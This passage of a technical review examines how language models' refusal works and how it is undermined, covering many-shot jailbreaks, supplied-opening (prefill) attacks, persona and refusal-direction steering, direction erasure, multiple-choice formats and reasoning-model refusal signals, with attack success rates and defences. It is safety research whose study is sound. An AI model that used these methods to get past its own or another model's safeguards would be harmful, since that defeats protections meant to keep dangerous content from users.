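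The experiments also give evidence on whether the refusal region covers all topics evenly. When the final request concerned deception, examples from the discrimination category alone had no effect. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A narrow set of examples apparently changes the model's behaviour only on the topic it covers, while a varied set changes it more generally.

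### The belief model

Bigelow and colleagues combined examples and steering in one formula. They describe a model's degree of "belief" in a concept, such as a persona with psychopathic traits, by which they mean only the probability that the model answers as that persona would. In this part, the log-odds are for adopting the persona, so a positive value means that the discouraged behaviour is more likely than not.

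By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds after reading some examples are the log-odds before reading them plus a term for the evidence:

log-odds = log [p(persona) / p(not persona)] + log [p(examples | persona) / p(examples | not persona)]

The first term is the prior, a constant b. The second is the evidence from the examples. Suppose that every example matches the persona and is k times as likely with the persona as without it. Each example then multiplies the odds by k, which adds log k to the log-odds, so the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

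Language models gain less from later examples than from earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds A·n^(−α) to the evidence. Approximating the sum over N examples by an integral gives a total of γ·N^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

Steering with strength m adds a third term, a·m, because the linear representation hypothesis implies a fixed shift in log-odds per unit of strength. The full model is

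log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

The midpoint, where the persona becomes more likely than not, comes from setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose the prior is −6 and the evidence is the square root of N, so γ = 1 and α = ½. Without steering, the evidence must reach 6 to offset the prior, so the midpoint is 6² = 36 examples. If steering adds 3, the evidence only has to reach 3 and the midpoint falls to 9, while if steering subtracts 3, the evidence has to reach 9 and the midpoint rises to 81.

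| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 9 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 7 | 0.999 |

The log-odds rise without jumps, and each example adds less than the one before. Near the midpoint, though, a small amount of steering can change the probability a lot, raising it from 0.12 to 0.73 at 16 examples. Without steering, the rise from 0.12 to 0.88 takes 48 more examples, from 16 to 64. That looks gradual on a linear axis but sudden on the logarithmic axis common in this field, where it spans only two doublings.

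### How well the belief model fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism. They used 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths. For each persona, they fitted a, b, γ and α, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. In the 8B Llama model, the predicted midpoints had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

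In the tests, the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona in half of the questions, so a general tendency to agree couldn't explain the results. But the tests didn't involve harmful requests, and choosing between two words is simpler than refusing a request or writing a long harmful answer. The researchers also found similar results on a task with three answers, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences (a correlation of 0.96).

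A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't rule out other formulas. The curves run from near 0 to near 1, so most S-shaped curves with four adjustable parameters would fit them closely. And the correlation compares probabilities, which hardly differ between log-odds of 6 and 12, so a basin in which the log-odds level off could go unnoticed.

The belief model and the power law of Anil and colleagues both give an S-shaped probability curve and can both fit the middle of it, but they differ at the extremes. In the worked example without steering, the belief model's negative log-likelihood is 4.0 at 4 examples, 2.1 at 16, 0.13 at 64 and about 0.00005 at 256. A power law with K = 0 would shrink it by the same proportion at each fourfold step. Once the behaviour is very likely, the power law's log-odds grow with the logarithm of N, much more slowly than the belief model's, which grow with the square root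 of N in this example.

Bigelow and colleagues also report limits to the formula. It fails at large steering strengths, where the models' answers drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples of the persona. In a smaller model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

The additive formula also does not show that examples and steering move activations the same way, because two influences can add up in the log-odds without sharing a direction inside the model. When the researchers recomputed the steering vector with examples already in the context, its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped sharply after the first example. The new vectors also steered the model less than the original when rescaled to the same length.

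### Activation drift as examples accumulate

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activation at the final token. They then plotted these activations in two dimensions, with axes derived from separate harmful and harmless prompts that had no examples before them.

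After one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. After 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay between them in order. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar drift in a harmless setting. When they replaced the labels for user and assistant with unrelated words, the activations of those words came to resemble those of the ordinary labels over the first few exchanges.

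This kind of movement can change behaviour abruptly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the log-odds of refusal are 4 times the horizontal coordinate, minus 8. If the five numbers of examples put the request at horizontal coordinates of 2.8, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, the steps are equal, but the refusal probability falls from 0.96 to 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.04. A steeper response in the later layers would make the change even sharper, without requiring a basin.

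However, the plots don't rule out a switch. Chen and colleagues describe the movement of each cluster's centre, which is an average over many contexts. A centre can move smoothly because every activation moves a little or because a growing share of them jump across. The order of the clusters also doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that each example adds an equal amount. The number of examples doubles at each step, so evenly spaced clusters would mean that later examples add less.

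The meaning of the harmless side of the map is also unclear. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the final token of a prompt tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse. The drift may therefore reflect a fading refusal signal in a model that still represents the request as harmful. Some of the drift could also come from the long context itself, since the prompts that defined the map had none. A run with the same number of harmless examples would separate this effect from the effect of the harmful content.

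### One safety example after the request

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests after 32 harmful examples, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The middle column gives the rates for an older defence that inserts ten examples of refusal into the prompt.

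| Model | No defence | Ten refusals inserted | One refusal appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The baselines need some care because the researchers elsewhere give two undefended rates for Qwen, 22.0 per cent at 32 examples and 39.5 per cent at 256. With up to 256 harmful examples, the defended rates stayed at or below 4.2 per cent for Llama and 3.5 per cent for Qwen.

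Results on ordinary tasks suggest that the appended exchange does not reduce harmful answers merely by distracting the model from the request. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell only from 78.1 to 77.8 per cent, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent. On a second set of harmless questions, Qwen's over-refusal rate doubled but remained low, rising from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent.

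The position of the added exchange strongly affected attack success. In Llama, the success rate was 58.0 per cent with the exchange at the start of the context, 42.5 per cent in the middle and 4.2 per cent at the end. The simple belief model doesn't predict this, because it adds up the evidence from all the examples regardless of order. It predicts that one refusal among 32 harmful answers will have a small effect wherever it appears.

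Anil and colleagues found that twenty refusals placed before the harmful examples cut attack success on Claude 2.0 only from 61 to 54 per cent, whereas a written warning placed both before and after the examples cut it to 2 per cent. These results also suggest that text close to the reply affects it much more than text far back.

Chen and colleagues say their defence pulls the request's activation back into the safe region. This cannot be literally true in these models, because attention draws only on earlier tokens and the added exchange comes after the request. The exchange can affect only the tokens that follow it, including the reply. The reversal they measured was in attack success, and they did not report the activations with the defence in place.

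### Are examples equivalent to fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues claim that reading N harmful examples is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them. One part of their argument is exact. Let W be a weight matrix in an MLP, A its input when the model reads the request alone, and A′ its input when the examples come first. The output changes from WA to WA′. A model without the examples would give the same output if its weights were

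W′ = W + W(A′ − A)Aᵀ / |A|²

because multiplying W′ by A gives WA′. With single numbers, suppose W is 4 and the examples raise the input from 2 to 3. The output rises from 8 to 12, and a weight of 6 would have given 12 from the original input. So the effect of the examples on this output can be written as a temporary change to the weights.

But the identity holds for any text that comes before the request, including a recipe or random words, so it doesn't show that the change resembles the one fine-tuning would make. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on the training examples fastest.

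For this second part, Chen and colleagues assume, based on earlier theoretical work, that the examples act like a gradient step, and they work out how such a step would shift the request's activation. They use a first-order approximation, which treats the model's response as a straight line and is accurate only for small steps. A shift large enough to turn refusal into compliance may not be small. More importantly, the calculation doesn't show that examples act like a gradient step in the first place.

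Their formula also fits their own results poorly. It divides the sum of the gradients by N, so 16 similar examples would shift the activation no further than one, but the drift grows with the number of examples. It also takes every gradient at the original weights, so the order of the examples would make no difference, but position made a very large difference in the defence experiment. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on the same examples and check whether the request's activation moves in the same direction. Until then, fine-tuning is only a useful analogy for many-shot prompting.

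### Newer and reasoning models

Newer models differ widely in how well they resist this attack. When Chen and colleagues tested models without a defence, the small Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B often gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for only about a tenth of requests. Attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 per cent against DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of examples.

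*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested many-shot attacks on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The attacks succeeded on less than 5 per cent of direct harmful requests, but on up to 25 per cent of those rephrased in the past tense. Longer reasoning did not clearly make the models more resistant to the rephrased requests. The researchers say this is because it is often debatable whether an answer to such a request breaks the rules.

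To avoid the ambiguity, they gave the models arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a marked passage. The passage contained many worked examples with wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. The attack succeeded more often when there were more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The one exception was that when the examples gave seven times the correct answer, a little reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the pattern.

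*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning protects a model most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and that it therefore adds the most robustness to models that are already robust.

The attack's low success rates on some newer models don't show whether training has flattened the curve or only raised it further. In the invented table, doubling C and halving α both give a probability of 0.02 at 16 examples, and the two probabilities differ clearly only with more examples. To find out, researchers would need to measure log-likelihoods as the number of examples grows. This is harder for reasoning models, because the probability of a harmful answer depends on the chain of thought the model writes first.

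## Following the decision through the answer and the reasoning

A model runs through its layers once for every token it writes, so a long reply takes hundreds of passes. Whether it refuses could be fixed before the first word, or could still change at any later one. To find out when the outcome becomes fixed, researchers write part of the reply themselves, intervene at chosen tokens or layers, or have the model generate many continuations from the same point.

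### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They ran each pair through harmful answers and measured the KL divergence at every token, which is zero when two models give the same next-token probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, which means safety training had mainly changed how these models begin their replies.

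Base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the words, which was enough to make the model look safe. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. When the researchers started the chat models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens.

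In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the concentration to how training works. When a model learns to predict a token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word 0.95, because the sentence is already an apology, the push is 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for probabilities close to 1, but later tokens in the Llama models they measured had probabilities of around 0.5, which would only halve the push. Qi and colleagues suggest another cause. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own replies, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, it rarely practises stopping a harmful answer halfway.

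More recent models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 supplied tokens cut refusal from about 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in several open models, and that 100 tokens brought Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, below 25 per cent. Training can also target more than the opening of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged method that, at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), training instead changes a written assessment that the model completes before it replies.

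Opening with a refusal also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply will be safe. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into refusals that were already well under way, and the models could go on to give a harmful answer. The first tokens seem to matter because the model continues whatever text precedes it, rather than making a final decision at the start.

### Replies with a supplied opening

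Kwon's July 2026 study examined what happens inside a model when someone else writes the first words of its answer. An affirmative opening cut refusal of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98 to 24 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100 to 15 per cent in Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The model still represents the request as harmful under this attack, so the failure to refuse must arise later.

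To look for the decision itself, Kwon returned to the weakened attack, under which the 1.5B model had refused some of the 70 requests and answered the rest. All 70 requests were harmful and had the same opening, so the difference between the two groups' mean activations should reflect the outcome more than the harm. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 with the harm direction, but it ranked a refused request above an answered one only 65 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.65). The harm direction did about as well, at 64 per cent. Steering along the new direction under the full-strength opening restored at most 7 per cent of refusals.

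A probe with freely fitted weights reached 85 per cent on the same requests, and Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions. But seventy requests are few for a probe of that size, and the results differ in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best single direction reached 85 per cent and the full probe reached 94. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the single direction did slightly better than the full probe. The weak result may therefore reflect one small model as much as it reflects refusal.

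Another vector changed the model's behavior much more effectively. Kwon averaged the activations over the first half of ordinary refusals and over the first half of replies under the attack, then added the difference back during the attack. The model again refused 74 per cent of new harmful requests, compared with none for a random vector of the same length. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12 to 18 per cent. Kwon describes this as transferring the model's whole refusing state rather than a single direction, but a difference between two averages is itself a direction, or at most one direction per token. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of comparison matters. The two sets of replies also contain different words, so part of the vector may just promote the words of a refusal.

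The evidence on timing is clearer. Adding the harm direction over the supplied opening and the first few generated tokens restored 42 per cent of refusals, as many as adding it over the whole reply. Adding it over the second half of the reply restored 6 per cent, even at double strength. Adding it over the whole reply at half strength restored none. This suggests a threshold, although greedy decoding would make almost any gradual effect look more abrupt.

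Kwon also stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the supplied opening. Refusal rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent when the same amount of attention was removed from other tokens. In the base model, which has no refusals to restore, the same intervention lowered the share of replies with harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent. Most of the opening's effect therefore comes from the ordinary tendency to continue a text, which base models also have.

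In a control relevant to any attempt to restore refusals, Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average from harmless requests. Every refusal came back, just as it did when the average came from harmful requests. Disrupting the continuation was enough to make the chat model default to refusing.

### Forming a refusal signal and acting on it

For a model to refuse, earlier layers have to build up a signal and later layers have to turn it into words. An experiment that only counts refusals can't show which step failed.

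*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, June 2026) argues that a compliant persona blocks the later step. Zhong and Li asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to play a compliant assistant and its opposite, and took the difference in mean activations as a persona direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests. The table gives the outcomes for Llama, where "degenerate" covers incoherent and partly leaking replies.

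| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Answered | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 instead | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Persona added, then erased at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then erased at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
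| Persona added, random direction erased at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Refusal fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent, but more than half of the replies were degenerate, so the drop is not a switch from refusing to complying. In Qwen, refusal fell less, from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent.

Zhong and Li base their case on the contrast between layers. Strengthening refusal before the persona vector was added did not raise the refusal rate, while strengthening it afterwards restored about two thirds of refusals. They put most weight on the recovery to 96.8 per cent when the persona direction was erased at layer 20, but that result is nearly guaranteed because the vector is added at the same layer. Erasure at layer 18 had no effect because the vector had not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because two layers had processed the altered activations by then and removing one direction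 still brought back most refusals.

They also argue that the persona can't be cancelling the refusal signal directly, because the two directions have a cosine similarity of only −0.18 in Llama. But even this overlap matters when the push is large. A persona vector of length 10 would move the activation 1.8 units down the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example used throughout, that would take a typical harmful request from 3 to 1.2, well past the boundary. Measuring the projection onto the refusal direction just after adding the persona vector would show whether the refusal signal is still present but unused, or whether ordinary steering has lowered it.

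Role-play prompts may need a similar two-part explanation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested them on Falcon-Mamba, a model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The attack succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time with the persona direction suppressed, 38.0 per cent with refusal strengthened, and 17.5 per cent with both changes. In Mistral-7B, which uses attention, both changes lowered the success rate only from 86 to 51 per cent.

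### Answering with a letter

Requiring an answer in a particular form can also stop a model from refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, giving them each question with and without the answer options. Llama refused some of the open questions in most of ten attempts, but almost never refused the same questions when it had to choose a letter. The instruction to reply with a letter triggered the change. Llama also picked the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

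The researchers followed both kinds of answer through the layers with a tuned lens, a tool that estimates from each layer's activation which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For open questions in Llama, the probability of a word that starts a refusal grew gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, that probability stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18.

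Epifantsev and colleagues propose that the attention heads that select the letter compete with refusal. When they switched off ten of these heads, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off other heads in the same layers changed little. The effect is real but small, and it was even smaller in Qwen.

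Their own measurements suggest that most of the suppression happens earlier. At layer 11, the open versions of frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The multiple-choice versions had about 0.04 at the same layer, several layers before the letter emerged, which is close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Some of the gap between open and multiple-choice versions may be an artefact of cosine similarity, as it may be for jailbreak prompts. If the projection itself is as low as these figures suggest, the letter format keeps the refusal signal from forming, whereas Zhong and Li's persona acts on a model that has already formed one.

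A multiple-choice score therefore says little about whether a model would refuse the same question in conversation.

### Deciding in the course of a chain of thought

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse or comply can occur at many more points because the model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues used resampling to find where it occurs. For each model, they chose 32 requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, but each completed chain led to nearly the same outcome every time. They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, had the model finish the reply ten times from each cut, and scored how far each reply complied.

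In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the ten outcomes soon agreed, often after a single sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Both openings had similar effects in a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the link between these openings and the outcomes probably came from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes converged more gradually. Many individual chains of reasoning also shifted slowly, so the gradual change in the average isn't just the result of combining abrupt changes at different sentences.

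GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four models in the study with documented training in reasoning about safety rules, which might be why its decision takes longer to settle. But only one model showed each pattern, so the difference could equally be due to size or design. The choice of requests also matters, because many others led to refusal whichever chain of reasoning the model wrote. For those, the outcome may be fixed before the reasoning begins.

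Early commitment also occurs outside refusal. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that on ordinary reasoning problems the probability of the final answer often becomes fixed in a single step, with up to 87 per cent of the reasoning tokens still to come. These jumps occur between steps of text, so they do not show whether the layers respond smoothly or abruptly within a single forward pass.

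### A signal that drops when the reasoning ends

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to tell refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They used it to track a refusal score from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the chain of thought. In safer models, such as the reasoning version of Qwen3, the score dropped little or not at all.

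The researchers interpreted the high plateau as an intention to refuse that is later suppressed. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Weakening 3 per cent of the heads brought attack success below 10 per cent, which is causal evidence that those heads affect the outcome.

The plateau is harder to interpret because the probe's training examples differed in harmfulness as well as in refusal, so it could have learned either. Ordinary chat models separate harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens, as described earlier. This suggests that the probe may mostly detect harmful content in the middle of the reasoning, and detect whether the model is about to refuse only at the closing template. If so, a vulnerable model does not lose a decision to refuse, because it never formed one. Scoring chains that discuss a harmful topic for a legitimate purpose,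 such as a news summary, would help to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in the probe's scores.

### How written reasoning resists steering

Steering a model towards compliance has to overcome any reasons to refuse that the model has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (May 2026) measured this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered along a difference-in-means direction computed from activations at the end of the request, and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

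| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

A direction taken from the end of the reasoning did little better with the original chain in place, at 43 per cent. The same steering worked far better without that chain, so the fixed chain evidently makes the model less likely to comply. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, the new text helped make it comply, and that text alone, without steering, was enough for 48 per cent of requests.

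The comparison does not include a run that omits both steering and reasoning. Removing the chain puts the model in an unusual format, which could account for part of the 70 per cent, so the 31-point gain may overstate how much the original reasoning weakened the effect of steering. The result also appears to conflict with Yin and colleagues, who found that cutting the reasoning short made models, including this one, refuse more often. But a chain of thought can reinforce either refusal or compliance, and the two groups used different requests. Yang and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused, so the chains they removed had led to refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues studied cases in which the reasoning often ended in a harmful answer.

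This may also explain why erasing a direction works less well in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues erased refusal directions from their four reasoning models, compliance with harmful requests rose, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value.

### Does refusal have a memory?

Without steering, a language model always produces the same activations from the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so its past can affect it only through words that are still in the context. This differs from a physical system with memory, such as a magnet, which can be in either of two states under the same present conditions, depending on its past.

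In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, using questions that the models sometimes refuse. After refusing one question, the models refused the next about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 to 33 per cent after answering one. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap, in which the distance between refusing and answering activations keeps the model doing whichever it did before.

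Much of the gap probably comes from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one question about weapons is likely to refuse another regardless of its previous response. When they shuffled the questions, the carry-over largely disappeared, although the activations for refusing and answering stayed as far apart as before. Evidently, the distance between the two groups is not enough by itself to make a decision persist.

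They also ran a better test on Llama, holding the question fixed and varying only the preceding outcome. By their figures, a previous refusal raised the chance of refusing by about 17 percentage points on one dataset and 5 on the other. The gaps in the main experiment, averaged over the three models, were 57 and 59 points. The fixed-question test used a selected set of questions, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but it supports only a modest effect of history. Harmless history seems to matter little. *ALTSTEER* reports that one harmless exchange on a related topic lowered the share of harmful requests that triggered its refusal detector only from 93.0 to 89.5 per cent.

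*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, November 2026) compares a harmful claim stated outright, the same claim as a question, and the question followed by an affirmation. The study uses "commitment" to mean the message's endorsement of the claim, not any commitment by the model, although the results at first resemble true path dependence. The question withdraws the endorsement and the affirmation restores it. In 108 matched sets, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6 per cent of the statements, 8.3 per cent of the questions and 19.4 per cent of the affirmed questions. Image generators showed a similar pattern.

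The researchers then selected 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. At layer 52 of 64, they subtracted the affirmed question's activations from the statement's over the last 21 positions, and added the difference while the model read the affirmed question. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases. Adding the difference makes those activations identical to the statement's, so the result mainly shows that the later layers depend on these positions for the decision.

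The researchers also tested parts of the difference separately. The part along the shift from statement to question restored refusal in 11 cases, and the remainder restored it in none. When they removed the first part's component along a separately measured refusal direction at the last two positions, it restored refusal in only one case. Adding the first part to the unaffirmed question did not produce refusal in any of the 13 cases, but it did in 11 after the researchers compensated for that question's lower starting point on the refusal direction.

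A graded signal with a threshold explains all of this. In a larger sample, the affirmation recovered 63 per cent of the drop in the refusal signal caused by the question. Suppose the boundary is at 2, as in the earlier example, the statement's signal is 2.2, and the question lowers it by 1. Recovering 63 per cent of that drop would raise the signal from 1.2 to 1.83, which is still below the boundary.

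| Form of the message | Position | Position after adding 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 2.20 | |
| Question | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Question, then affirmation | 1.83 | 2.20 |

With greedy decoding, the model refuses only the statement. Adding the missing 0.37 restores refusal for the affirmed question but not for the plain one, which is the dependence on starting state that Xu and colleagues observed. The affirmed question is a different text from the statement, and the model's response to it is slightly too weak to trigger refusal, so the effect doesn't involve memory.

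Other findings also indicate that compliance persists because of the text already in the answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 went back to refusing more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 tokens of the answer had been supplied. A model locked into a compliant state should not return to refusing so readily.

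Steering allows a stricter test, because the results a model stores for earlier tokens can keep traces of the steering that do not appear in the text. An experimenter could steer the model while it writes its chain of thought, then stop steering and have it answer twice, once using the stored results and once after recomputing them from the text alone. Yang and colleagues' 48 per cent comes from the second kind of run. A higher rate with the stored results would show that the steering had a lasting effect beyond the words. That effect could still be a passive residue, so the experimenter would also have to check whether it fades as the answer gets longer or whether the layers keep renewing it.

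## Comparing models before and after safety training

The experiments so far start from a finished chat model, so they can't show which parts of its refusal geometry come from safety training. Safety training could create a refusal direction from one that had no effect in the base model. It could also rotate an existing refusal direction, so that refusal depends on a different mixture of features, or strengthen it, either by moving harmful requests further along it or by making later layers respond to it more.

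### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. Arditi and colleagues had assumed that models learn to refuse only during that training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions, and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of these requests and the chat models 90 per cent. Both refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests.

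A base model's training text may include conversations in which an assistant declines requests. Qwen and Gemma were released after ChatGPT, so they may have learned refusals from its outputs. But LLaMA 1, whose web data is older than ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. Refusal also depends heavily on how the prompt is framed. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests, but it refused all of them once the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant. Many of those refusals were only claims not to understand.

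Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version made the base models refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. Erasing the direction removed nearly all refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models, so safety training apparently strengthened a mechanism that already existed in them. But erasure didn't work in the LLaMA 1 base model. In its chat version, Vicuna 7B, erasing the chat model's direction worked, but erasing the base model's didn't. Training seems to have added something new there, although LLaMA 1's replies were generally poor, which makes the comparison less reliable.

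### Directions that transfer one way

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite test, applying a difference-in-means direction from each base model to its chat version. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful requests with a direction erased and on 100 harmless requests with one added.

| Chat model | Harmful, unaltered | Harmful, own direction erased | Harmful, base direction erased | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
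|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Researchers comparing base and chat models concluded that training changes the refusal direction. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the chat model's. The exception came from Qwen, where erasing the base model's direction from the chat model's activations removed most refusals. By contrast, a direction for true and false statements from base Llama flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as the chat model's own direction did.

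For Gemma, this seems to contradict Kissane and colleagues, who found one mechanism in both versions. Both results can hold if the difference-in-means vector rotates while the axis that controls refusal stays the same. In the two-dimensional example, refusal depends only on the horizontal coordinate, with the boundary at 2, and the chat model's vector is (2, 0). Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ mostly in topic in the base model, so that its vector is (0.4, 2). The two vectors then have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. Adding the chat vector to a harmless request at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), which causes refusal in either model. Adding the base vector moves it to (1.4, 3), which doesn't. Erasing the base vector from a harmful request at (3, 1) moves it to (2.69, −0.54), which still causes refusal.

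A low cosine similarity between the two vectors doesn't necessarily mean that training built a new mechanism. The Gemma results are consistent with training having moved harmful requests much further along an axis that already existed. For Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues report that erasing the base model's direction lowered the base model's own refusal rate only from 21 to 17 per cent, so that direction may never have been a good measure of refusal.

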